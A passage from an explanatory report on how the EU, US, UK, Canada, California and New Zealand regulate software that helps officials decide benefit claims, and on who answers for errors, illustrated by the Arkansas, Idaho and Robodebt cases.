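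A provider has an obvious interest in choosing the lower class, but even an honest provider's choice may not reflect how much the system influences decisions. The Act classifies a system by the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, whereas its influence depends on how an agency's workers use it. Suppose two agencies buy the same summariser, and its instructions require workers to review the original reports. One agency allows two and a half hours for a file like Doyle's, enough to read all of it, and the other allows 20 minutes. The summary will probably influence far more decisions at the second agency, but the product is exempt at both.

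The European Commission addresses part of this problem. A provider cannot rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service if its overall presentation of the system promotes high-risk uses. If it markets a general-purpose system for almost any use without clear limits, the system's intended purpose will include the high-risk uses. An agency that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can take on the provider's duties. A manager might well cause this by telling workers to decide from the summary alone.

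But workers may stop opening the reports without such an instruction, because the queue is long. In that case, nobody has deliberately changed the system's purpose. The Act calls predictable use of this kind "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and defines it as falling outside the intended purpose. The exemption also removes the provider's duty to monitor the system after launch, so the provider loses a way to discover that workers have stopped checking.

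Classification by purpose has advantages. A company needs to know its duties before it sells a product, and so before any agency has used it. It could hardly design one product to comply if its classification varied from one town hall to the next. The Act also aims for the same classification in every member state. A better answer may be to keep the test of purpose but require more evidence for it. The Commission can amend the four conditions by delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It could, for instance, exempt a summariser only if the provider had measured how often the software leaves out facts that would change a decision.

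### The argument for an exemption

Without Article 6(3), the list would make many trivial tools high-risk. The European Commission places even a chatbot that looks up an applicant's age within point 5(a), because the decision may depend on the answer. If that chatbot were high-risk, its provider would need a risk management system, a quality management system, detailed technical documentation and a plan for monitoring it after launch. A small municipality might keep looking up ages by hand, which is slower and produces its own mistakes. Regulators would also have less time for the systems that recommend who should lose a benefit.

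Exempt tools can also help applicants. Someone who applies in a language that nobody in the office reads may be better off with a machine translation today than with a human translator next month. But the argument for exemption is weaker for translation. The Commission considers translation not decisive for eligibility, yet a mistranslated sentence about washing could harm an applicant as much as the missing note harmed Doyle. The Act offers little between a short assessment and the full set of high-risk duties, so the Commission has to treat software that translates medical evidence much like either a tool that finds duplicates or one that recommends refusals.

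Law firms have drawn different lessons from the draft. Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers had expected. William Fry emphasised that the Commission had resisted pressure to read the high-risk class broadly. The two readings are compatible, because the Commission treats the list of uses as closed but makes it difficult for a tool that evaluates individual applicants to leave the class. It is fairly generous to summaries and translations.

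### When the rules apply

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the final guidelines as of early December 2026, so the examples of benefit tools could still change. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that the draft came after the guidelines' 2 February deadline. The Commission then extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, it has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year.

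The duties for the uses in Annex III will also start later than planned, on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Union changed the date in the amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. One reason was a lack of technical standards explaining how providers could comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

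Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, but only for systems that were on the market or in service before 2 December 2027. A high-risk benefits tool that first appears in 2028 must comply from the start. A model meets the cutoff if its first copy appeared before that date. If a company supplies a model to one agency in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others, and an agency that installs it in 2029 still has until August 2030.

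A significant change to the design ends this grace period. That stops a provider from claiming the grace period for what is really a new product, but it may also discourage fixes. An agency that learns in 2028 that its model underestimates the needs of people recovering from strokes would have a reason to delay a major redesign, because the improved model would have to meet all the high-risk requirements immediately.

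## Rules that cover any tool that assists

Under the US and EU tests, a summariser like the one in Marian Doyle's case can fall outside the heaviest duties if an official really reviews the records it summarises. Britain and Canada have rules with a much lower threshold, under which a public body takes on duties as soon as a tool helps an official decide, however free the official is to disagree with it. This avoids much of the argument about how much influence a tool must have before duties apply. But the duties can be light, and each department still has to recognise that its tool qualifies.

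### The British transparency standard

Since February 2024, UK government departments have had to describe certain software in a public register, using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The duty applies if a tool deals directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on a decision-making process that affects them. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) defines that phrase broadly, to include any tool that "meaningfully assists, supplements, or fully automates" such a process, and gives triage and scoring as examples. Software that handles what people wrote in an application or complaint can also qualify.

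The same technique can need a record in one office and none in another:

| Technique | Needs a record | Usually needs none |
|---|---|---|
| Turning images into text | Digitising application forms | Digitising documents for an archive |
| Summarising with a language model | Summarising the public's submissions for officials who will decide | Summarising an internal meeting |
| Recognising faces | Checking a passport applicant's identity | Unlocking a work phone |
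| Statistical modelling | Choosing which patients to add to the Covid-19 shielding list | Estimating total demand for a service |

The government separates the two kinds of digitising because software may read some people's handwriting badly. A misread word on an application form could deprive the applicant of a service. In an archive, it usually affects nobody's case, although a department would have to reconsider if people later needed those documents to prove they were entitled to a pension.

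The government also excludes from the duty software that decides whether two records belong to the same person, for instance to clean up a database. This exclusion is harder to defend. Doyle's agency matched her name against its existing records when she applied. If the software had merged her file with the file of another M. Doyle who already had a carer, the agency might have turned her away. By the government's own reasoning about context, that use should require a record.

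The duty also does not cover many care decisions. It binds central government, including executive agencies and similar bodies that serve the public, but is only a recommendation for local councils, which arrange most publicly funded home care in England. So a council whose social workers use a language model to draft assessments need not publish anything about it. Some councils publish anyway. Camden, in London, has a record for a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

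A record sets out what a tool is for, who owns and supplied it, what data it uses, what the human reviewers do and what could go wrong. The standard does not require departments to reach any level of accuracy, to tell applicants that software played a part in their cases or to offer a new route of appeal. Departments can leave out of the record anything they could refuse to release under freedom of information law, such as details that would help people evade a fraud check. The government expects that departments will rarely have to hide a tool's existence.

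### What one benefits record contains

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, published its first record on 10 February 2025, a year after the standard became mandatory. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* concerns a benefit for people whose disability or illness limits how much they can work.

A claimant types a health condition into the online form. The software converts the words into 384 numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the closest entry on the department's list of recognised conditions. Another program registers the claim under that entry's code. An agent, prompted on screen to check the code and the medical evidence, then reviews the case and decides whether to award the benefit.

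The version DWP introduced in 2020 compared spellings, so it could turn "chronic fatigue" into "chronic renal failure". It matched only 35 percent of conditions correctly. The current model, from 2024, got 87 percent right in a test on 360 conditions, and DWP reports a later monthly average of 91.4 percent. DWP says the two versions saved 42,500 working hours over 780,000 cases, or about three minutes a case.

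DWP describes the human's role inconsistently. It says that the tool makes no decision and that only an agent decides, but one passage describes eligibility as a decision made "by the system - with the agent overseeing". This is probably loose drafting, because the steps DWP sets out leave the award to the agent. But DWP itself lists the risk that the human review will not be meaningful. In response, it says it has trained staff to check the result and gives them that task on the screen.

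Within weeks, the campaign group Big Brother Watch warned of that risk in *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025), saying that agents who simply accept the match would be rubber-stamping it. The risk can't be assessed from the record because DWP does not disclose how often agents correct a code or how a wrong code affects a claim. The tool has handled roughly 170,000 cases a year. If each case involved one condition, an error rate of 8.6 percent would leave agents about 14,600 wrong matches to find each year.

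DWP also says it constantly reviews the tool's accuracy, but elsewhere in the record it admits that a planned check of live matches is still outstanding because operational staff "seem to be content" with the results. A critic could not have found this contradiction without the register, but the standard does not require DWP to resolve it.

### How far departments comply

Publication started slowly. Big Brother Watch counted 47 records in February 2025, more than half of them from the previous two months. The total rose to 59 by May and 125 by April 2026, when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments kept their promise to publish a record before the end of 2025 for every tool within the mandate that they had identified as of March that year.

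That is progress, but the promise left out arm's-length bodies, tools that departments adopted after March 2025 and any tool that a department had failed to recognise as covered. Each organisation draws up its own list. The Government Digital Service has nonetheless described the result as "a full picture" of how central government services use algorithms. But two months after the deadline, Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in operation (*Government Departments*, Murray, 2026). Without that total, nobody can calculate what share of the tools has a record.

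The standard is government policy, not law, so ministers enforce it mainly through funding. Murray told Parliament that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funding for a tool within the mandate. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) gives a softer version of the rule, under which a team that answers "no" to publishing must explain why but does not automatically lose its funding. A check on new spending also gives ministers little leverage over a tool that a department bought years ago.

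Freedom of information law has been used to challenge delays in publishing. In January 2025 someone asked DWP for a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the register. The department refused, saying it would publish the information later and that early release could mislead people. In September the Information Commissioner ordered DWP to release the list (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2025). The Commissioner accepted that full records need careful checking but pointed out that the request was only for names, some of the tools were already in use or close to tender, and DWP had set no date for publication.

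### Canada's directive and its four impact levels

Canada's federal government uses a similarly broad test but attaches more duties to it. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to software that makes or supports an administrative decision, one that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. It also applies to software used for "a related assessment about a client". *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024) proposes other changes to the wording but keeps that phrase. A tool that rates an applicant's needs is therefore covered even if a different official later decides on the benefit.

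Despite its name, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies whether or not a human is involved in the decision. It covers systems that only provide information to an officer, and it includes fixed rules as well as machine learning. It also covers pilots once their output contributes to decisions about real people. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the main child benefit, is also exempt under the law that set it up.

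Before launch, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current questionnaire, which the government explains in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. The score as a percentage of the maximum puts the system in one of four levels. The table combines the current score bands with the duties in the version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that was in force in 2024:

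| Level | Impact | Score | Who approves the system | Can software make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | No special approval | Yes |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | No special approval | Yes |
| III | High | 51–75% | The department's deputy head | No |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | The Treasury Board | No |

Other duties in that version also grew with the level. They included outside expert review, notice to applicants, staff training and an individual explanation when the department refused a benefit. These would help an applicant much more than an entry in the British register would.

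Oddly, safeguards can lower a system's impact level enough to loosen the rules on human involvement. Suppose a system for allocating home care scores 90 risk points, or 53 percent, which puts it in Level III. If the department earns at least 60 of the 75 points for safeguards, it can deduct 15 percent from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45 percent, and the system drops to Level II. Data checks and consultation may well make the system safer, but under the 2024 duties they could also remove the requirement that a person make the final decision.

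Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. A team that has never studied how its tool affects disabled applicants could therefore be assigned a lower level than a team that has studied this and found a problem. Publication reduces this risk because outsiders can challenge implausible answers. The government also requires a second assessment just before launch and regular updates afterwards.

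### Chinook

Even a test this broad can miss a widely used tool. In 2018, Canada's immigration department introduced Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel, to speed up decisions on visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Chinook takes details from the main case system and displays many applications in rows, so that an officer can work through them without opening each file. It can also display risk indicators and offer standard wording for an officer's refusal notes.

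The department told a parliamentary committee in 2022 that Chinook used no artificial intelligence and contained no decision-making algorithm, and that officers made every decision. It did not treat Chinook as an automated decision system and published no Algorithmic Impact Assessment for it.

The directive can apply to software that makes no decisions, and the department may well have been right that Chinook made none. The government's current guidance covers software that gives an officer information during the decision, which is Chinook's main purpose. Its spreadsheet rows show some facts about an applicant and leave others a few clicks away, and its ready-made refusal wording saves effort only for an officer who refuses. The department's better argument is that Chinook predates April 2020, so the directive would apply only after a significant modification. The department is also the first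 to judge whether a new version amounts to one.

Applicants who challenged Chinook in the Federal Court had little success. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man from Iran lost his challenge to the use of the software after an officer refused him a work permit. The judge found that the officer had made the decision, though with input that software had assembled. In the judge's view, the court had to assess whether the decision was reasonable on the record, whether or not artificial intelligence had played a part.

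This is an ordinary way for a court to review an official's decision, and it lets an applicant whose refusal makes no sense win without proving anything about software. It does not help an applicant whose refusal seems reasonable but omits a fact the officer never saw, as happened with Doyle's award. An impact assessment is meant to catch that kind of problem before any case reaches a court, but Chinook never had one.

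### California's empty list

California had a similar result with a different kind of law, a 2023 statute that required the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system in state agencies. The definition covers software that assists or replaces human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including those about access to health care, housing and jobs.

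The first inventory listed none. The department had relied on self-reports from nearly 200 state bodies. Press coverage in 2025 pointed to software that seemed an obvious candidate, such as the prison system's scores for estimating whether people will reoffend and the fraud scores the unemployment agency had applied to claims.

An agency could have had an arguable reason for each omission, such as that a score is one factor among many or that the agency no longer uses the tool. The word "assist" was supposed to rule out the first reason. But because nobody checked the returns against contracts or budgets, agencies could in practice apply a narrower test than the legislature had written.

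### New Zealand's narrower standard

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has taken the opposite approach. Its *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, last reviewed in 2026, applies only if a decision involves "no substantial human involvement" and could affect someone's support or obligations. One example is renewing an unemployment benefit when the person meets all the criteria and the case raises no issues.

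Within that scope the duties are strong, and all of them would have been useful to Doyle's daughter. The ministry must check in advance, as far as possible, that a process will not deny people what they are entitled to. It must tell each person what it decided, how automation contributed, who is accountable and how to appeal. A human must hear the appeal and have the power to correct the decision and to look beyond the part the software handled.

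She would probably get none of it under this standard, because a nurse visited her mother and a worker signed. The standard does not define "substantial", so the ministry could count even a quick approval as substantial human involvement, although a careful reader would object to counting a click.

The standard is least satisfactory on bias. If the ministry cannot remove or sufficiently reduce the bias in an automated process, it must add substantial human involvement, and the decision then no longer counts as automated. The ministry can do the same when monitoring reveals a problem with a live system. So a tool too biased to run alone can keep advising a worker, and the standard's duties to monitor and explain it no longer apply.

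The ministry can reasonably reply that adding a person who knows the case is often the right remedy, and that a separate framework on privacy, human rights and ethics still applies to the process. Canada takes the reverse approach, in which a system's risk determines how much human involvement it needs, and the department's other duties still apply after it adds a person.

### Software that follows written rules

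Some rules exclude a tool before anyone asks how it influences a worker, because of the way it produces its output. The US memo on high-impact AI does this to software that only follows written rules, and the EU's AI Act probably does too. The table applies five sets of rules to two of the tools in Doyle's case, assuming that each set binds her agency:

| Rules | The table that turns her score into hours | The summariser |
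|---|---|---|
| UK transparency standard | Unclear, because a tool must use "complex algorithms" | Needs a record |
| Canada's directive | Covered, unless it only applies criteria set in law | Covered |
| New Zealand's standard | Covered only if the worker's part is not substantial | Probably not covered, because it makes no choice between actions |
| US memo M-25-21 | Not covered | Covered, and high-impact if its output is a principal basis |
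| EU AI Act | Probably not covered | Covered, but outside the high-risk class if the worker reviews the reports |

The US and EU rules therefore cover the summariser, which the worker could have bypassed by opening the file, but not the scoring table, which she could depart from only by writing down a reason. Some real tools that follow written rules constrain workers even more. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool sets a funding class that no official can change, and eCAT determines which questions a US disability examiner sees next.

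There are good reasons to treat written rules differently from learned models. Anyone who has the rules can work out the result by hand. A learned model can fail in ways its developers did not foresee, so it needs kinds of testing that a points table does not. Lawmakers also had to limit the scope of the law, since a law on AI that covered every spreadsheet formula would be impossible to enforce.

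Those reasons are weaker when the agency keeps the rules secret, and they don't show that a rule is right. If an agency misreads the law when it writes its scoring instructions, the mistake affects every applicant in the same position.

An agency could use the exclusion deliberately. It could, for example, train a model on 40,000 past awards, find which answers best predict the hours that workers gave, and round the results into a points table. The table would suggest nearly the same hours as the model and carry over any bias in the old awards, but the agency could argue that the table only applies rules that people wrote. The New Zealand standard avoids this problem because it covers both business rules and patterns that software derives from data.

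Canada's directive comes closest to drawing the line by what the software does for the official. It excludes systems that only perform calculations or apply straightforward criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. It covers systems whose rules people devised using their experience and judgment, and systems that take over judgment an official would otherwise exercise. Deciding that help with dressing is worth 6 points and supervision in the shower only 3 takes judgment, so the directive would cover Doyle's scoring table if her agency had devised the points itself.

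Canada's exemption is harder to apply when a table is itself part of the law, like Australia's method for classifying older people. The exemption covers software that follows legislated rules without replacing judgment. Deciding how much help a frail person needs is normally a matter of judgment, even when the law sets out the table, which would weaken a Canadian department's claim that a similar tool simply applies the law.

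## Who answers for the decision

A tool's legal class determines what an agency must do before using it, but not who must answer when a decision is wrong. The summariser, the nurse's rating, the points table and the worker's approval all contributed to Marian Doyle's 10 hours. Her daughter could ask any of several people to account for the result, and each could truthfully point to someone else.

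### What accountability means

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask about it, and to face consequences if the explanation is not good enough. It differs from causation, because Doyle's own answer helped cause the low award, but nobody would ask her to account for it. It differs from blame, because the head of an agency may owe the public an explanation for a fault she is not to blame for. It also differs from legal liability, because a court can order a state to pay compensation without finding that any individual behaved badly, and an official who did behave badly may be immune from a lawsuit.

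In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for them. Software adds more people, and each of their choices may have been defensible by itself. One person chose the summariser, another decided that supervision in the shower was worth 3 points, and a manager set the number of files a worker must finish in a day.

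Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes after the autopilot disconnected, and paid less attention to how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

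Doyle's worker could easily end up in the same position. She signed the decision, and the daughter has probably never heard of the company that made the summariser.

### Should responsibility follow control?

The argument for matching responsibility to control has four steps:

1. A person can fairly take the blame for a harmful decision only if she could have recognised the problem and done something about it.
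2. A worker who signs a decision that software has guided can do both only if she has the authority to depart from the tool, the information to see its error, the time to look, and no penalty for disagreeing.
3. Other people normally decide whether she has these things.
4. So if one of them is missing, the blame belongs mainly to whoever withheld it, even though the worker signed.

Ministers and ships' captains answer for things they could not have known about, and a critic could use this to attack the first step. But ministers and captains owe only an explanation and sometimes a resignation. Those duties come with a powerful office, and few people think worse of a captain's character because a sailor made a mistake. It would be strange to hold a caseworker to the same rule.

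Each of the four things in the second step is missing for some real workers. Australia's aged care delegates sign a funding class that they have no authority to change. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment could barely tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Doyle's 140 pages would take more than two hours to read. Polish job centre staff feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a result.

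The condition about penalties needs qualifying, because disagreeing nearly always has some downside and a professional should accept a small one. Having to spend ten minutes writing a reason does not excuse a worker who knows that the applicant needs more help, but a credible threat to her job might.

On this argument, Doyle's worker bears little blame for the missing note. She had the authority to override, but no reason to look for the note and no time to find it by chance. She should still answer for what she could see, because ten hours looked low and she could have telephoned the nurse.

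The main objection is that this gives everyone an excuse. The worker blames the software, her manager blames the company that built it, and the company blames the agency that chose the settings. A worker who hears that the tool's mistakes are not her fault may also stop looking for them, since people tend to rely less on automation when they expect to answer for their decisions.

A defender can reply that the argument moves responsibility to other people but does not cancel it. The worker remains answerable for what she controls, including reporting faults she cannot fix, and her manager answers for the workload. The Australian Public Service Commission took much the same position in September 2024, after its inquiry into Robodebt, the unlawful debt scheme. The commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, wrote that leaders who delegate work "retain accountability" for it and must ensure that their teams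 have the resources, time, capability and information to do it well.

The reply works only if somebody has recorded in advance who controls what. Otherwise, an inquiry has to reconstruct this from emails years later, when the people concerned may have left.

### From the worker to the legislature

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Her reading of the file and her notes | Whether she used the time and authority she had, and reported faults she noticed |
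| Supervisor | Caseloads and the response to overrides | Why a 140-page file got 20 minutes, and how she treated workers who disagreed with the tool |
| Official who accepted the risk | The decision to start using the tool | What the tests found, and why the benefits justified the remaining risk |
| Agency | The scoring rules, notices and appeals | The result itself, whoever caused the error |
| Vendor | Design, instructions and disclosure of defects | Faults it knew about or should have found, and the truth of its sales claims |
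| Legislature | The legal method, the budget and the exceptions | A method that allows no correction, or a budget too small for the needs it recognises |

The official who accepted the risk is often the hardest to identify. The US memo M-25-21 requires that official to sign the impact assessment, but only for high-impact tools. If Doyle's agency had bought its summariser as ordinary office software, it might have a signed invoice but no signed record of who accepted the risk.

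The agency's duty is broader than anyone else's because it does not depend on fault. An applicant cannot investigate the software's supply chain, so the agency should explain and correct her result before arguing with its vendor over fault.

Legislatures are easy to overlook because they set budgets long before any particular case is decided. If the money covers only 10 hours for most people, better software will not get them 16. Brown, Richardson and colleagues warn in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that a new tool can conceal a spending cut. The public may then argue about the technology when it should be arguing about the budget.

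### The duties that public law leaves with the agency

Public law mostly treats the decision as the agency's own, and a court can set it aside without finding an individual at fault. In Britain, Australia and other common-law countries, two long-standing rules are directly relevant to software.

When a statute gives a power to a particular official, the rule against unlawful delegation generally prevents that official from passing it to someone else without legal authority. Some legislatures have given that authority for software. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. An agency without such a law would have difficulty defending a system that decided cases by itself, and might have to show that its workers actually made the decisions they signed.

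The other rule forbids an official to fetter her discretion, which means treating a policy as binding when the law gives her a choice. She may follow a general policy, but she must be willing to consider a case that it does not fit. Suppose the law lets Doyle's worker set the hours and her manager tells her never to depart from the table. An award of 10 hours would then be open to challenge even if 10 were a reasonable number. The rule helps much less when the method is part of the law, as in Australian aged care, because the official then has no discretion to fetter. In that case the complaint belongs with the legislature or whoever made the rules.

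Agencies must also often give reasons for their decisions. In the US, this duty is part of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes something from a person. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the state must give welfare recipients notice with reasons, and a hearing, before ending their benefits. Brown and colleagues explain that the same protection applies when a state reduces benefits. Officials must also follow "ascertainable standards", written rules detailed enough for a person to check whether the decision was fair.

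Courts disagree about how much a notice must reveal about software. A federal court in Idaho required the state to tell people which scores the assessor had given them and what the assessor had observed, but did not require it to mention the tool that processed the scores. A federal court in Arkansas required notices to refer to the relevant assessment answers, the person's group and the algorithm, but did not require them to explain the whole design. The Idaho version would give Doyle most of what she needs, because a letter showing a zero for bathing, based only on what she told the nurse, would lead her daughter to the mistake.

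### Arkansas

In Arkansas, control over disability care hours moved from the nurse who met the applicant to software. *ARChoices*, by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented many of the claimants, describes the stages. Until 2013, a state nurse visited the applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided the weekly hours of care. From 2013, the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still decided the hours. In 2016, the nurse still asked the questions, but software sorted each person into one of 23 groups, which determined the hours.

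Under a nurse's assessment, Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours a week of paid care from his parents. Under the new system he got 32, although Brown and colleagues report that his condition had not changed. This 43 percent cut matched the average that claimants alleged in court. Some claimants said they had gone without food or stayed in soiled clothes.

In *Court ordered information*, the Arkansas Department of Human Services explains the change by saying that the federal Medicaid authority approved its new programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool to allocate hours. But a method can be consistent and still give a whole group of people too little care.

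The claimants won at first on procedure. Seven of them sued in January 2017, arguing that the agency had adopted the algorithm without proper public notice. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour that year in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. According to Brown and colleagues, the agency had proposed its new rule without mentioning that an algorithm would replace the nurse's discretion. That omission gives some support to Talbert's argument that software can amount to an unpublished rule.

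In May 2018 a judge barred the agency from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule. Four days later, the agency issued an emergency rule that let it continue. Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that the judge found this to be contempt of court.

The agency was also under federal pressure. A federal official told it by email that the state "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. So a state court had forbidden the algorithm, the federal authority had forbidden the obvious alternative, and the nurses had no say in either decision.

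In 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court* reports a dissent by Chief Justice Dan Kemp, who thought the agency had got round the judge's order by "running to the legislature" for its emergency rule. Kemp also noted that nothing in the record indicated the agency had asked the federal authority about another method. An agency that blames an outside constraint should at least be able to show that it tried to change that constraint.

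The procedural victory was limited because an agency can correct its procedure and keep the tool. Arkansas brought back an amended algorithm after public consultation. After continued public pressure, lawmakers forced the agency to abandon it.

Its replacement led to another lawsuit, this time against officials personally. The three claimants had each been receiving 30 to 33 hours of care a week, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit* (2022). The new system ended care for one and significantly cut it for the other two.

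US officials normally have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied this immunity to the agency's leaders. It reasoned that the right to adequate notice was clearly established and that these officials had been directly involved in forming, implementing and enforcing the policies at issue. The ruling required them to defend the case but did not find them liable. It still let the claim proceed against people who had designed the process, whom the argument from control would also hold accountable.

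In 2025, however, the same court ruled against Gillian Filyaw, who had argued that a notice ending her Medicaid coverage in Nebraska was constitutionally inadequate. ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* explains that the state's immunity barred her claim because she had not alleged a continuing violation. In a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), her lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. A person can therefore have a strong complaint about a notice even though no federal court will order an official to correct it.

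### Idaho

From 2011, Idaho used a digital tool to calculate annual care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. An assessor scored how much help a person needed with tasks such as eating and dressing, then typed the scores into the tool. Managers could raise the resulting budget only if the person's "health and safety" required more, and the state had not defined that phrase.

Larkin Seiler has cerebral palsy and worked for an engineering firm. His budget fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. The class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, eventually included more than 4,000 people. Their lawyers obtained the formula, which was a spreadsheet.

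Brown and colleagues describe the court's 2016 findings. The state built the tool from 733 records, the only ones it considered complete and reliable in an already small set of 3,512. Assessors had to copy answers from some 17 pages onto worksheets, which made mistakes likely. The state knew it should update the tool every year to reflect current costs, but did not. It also never checked whether the budgets were large enough.

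Assessors had no control over any of these faults except a copying error. A perfectly careful assessor would still have entered accurate scores into a bad formula. The court held that the results were arbitrary enough to violate due process.

Although a private company held the copyright in the assessment booklet, the court also ordered the state to disclose the parts that people needed for an appeal, under conditions that protected the company. The state also had to plan for every participant to have a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut, since many could not have managed an appeal alone.

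In both states, the people who received care were harmed first, losing money or hours of care while the litigation went on. Relatives filled the gap without pay, or the recipients went without help. The plaintiffs sued the agencies and their leaders, who could change the system, rather than the nurses and assessors. Court orders stopped some of the harm but could not make up for care that people had already missed, including a year of baths.

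### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, under the scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency claimed that people had been overpaid benefits. It based these claims on income averaging, which took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Robodebt was closer to an automated decision than to a decision-support tool, but no other case so fully documents a government's search for the people responsible.

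Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging spread her A$26,000 income across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appeared to have hidden income during the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. The Robodebt scheme unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in debts against hundreds of thousands of people, according to The Conversation's *Robodebt royal commissioner makes multiple referrals for prosecution*.

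Even people who were cooperating could be harmed. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had agreed to a payment plan when the agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) recounts that she told reporters she could not then afford medical care for her sick daughter.

Some frontline staff knew that something was wrong. In anonymous submissions to the public inquiry, employees said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023, *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*). Anonymous accounts are weak evidence of what any particular manager knew, but the Australian Public Service Commission also found that frontline and junior staff had properly raised concerns and that nobody had listened. These staff had enough information to see the error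 but no authority to stop it, so reporting it was about all that anyone could fairly ask of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended proper channels for staff feedback, and that senior managers spend time in frontline roles.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt severely criticised ministers as well as the scheme. *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, by Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had failed to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the proposal was lawful. It also found that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Bill Shorten,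 a minister from the rival party, read out both findings in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

The public service then investigated 16 of its own people, whom ministers, agencies and the Royal Commission had referred. It found that 12 had breached the code of conduct, 97 times in all. Two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of those breaches. Among other things, Campbell caused income averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew or ought to have known that the debts could be inaccurate. The investigators did not uphold an allegation that she had misled Cabinet. Leon misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman in 2019.

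Neither of them faced a penalty, because the commission cannot sanction someone who has left. It could not formally investigate former heads until Parliament changed the law in August 2024. For five years, the two must disclose the findings if asked when seeking work with the public service. The investigators recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four people still employed, one of whom retired before being penalised. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*, several others had resigned or retired before or during the inquiries.

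Criminal accountability went no further. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its inspector found that decision flawed because the NACC's head had a conflict of interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The investigation began in April 2025, and the NACC announced the results on 11 March 2026 (NACC, 2026).

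The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and in 2017, Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC referred neither to prosecutors. Their key admissions, made during its investigation, were inadmissible in a criminal court, and the remaining evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

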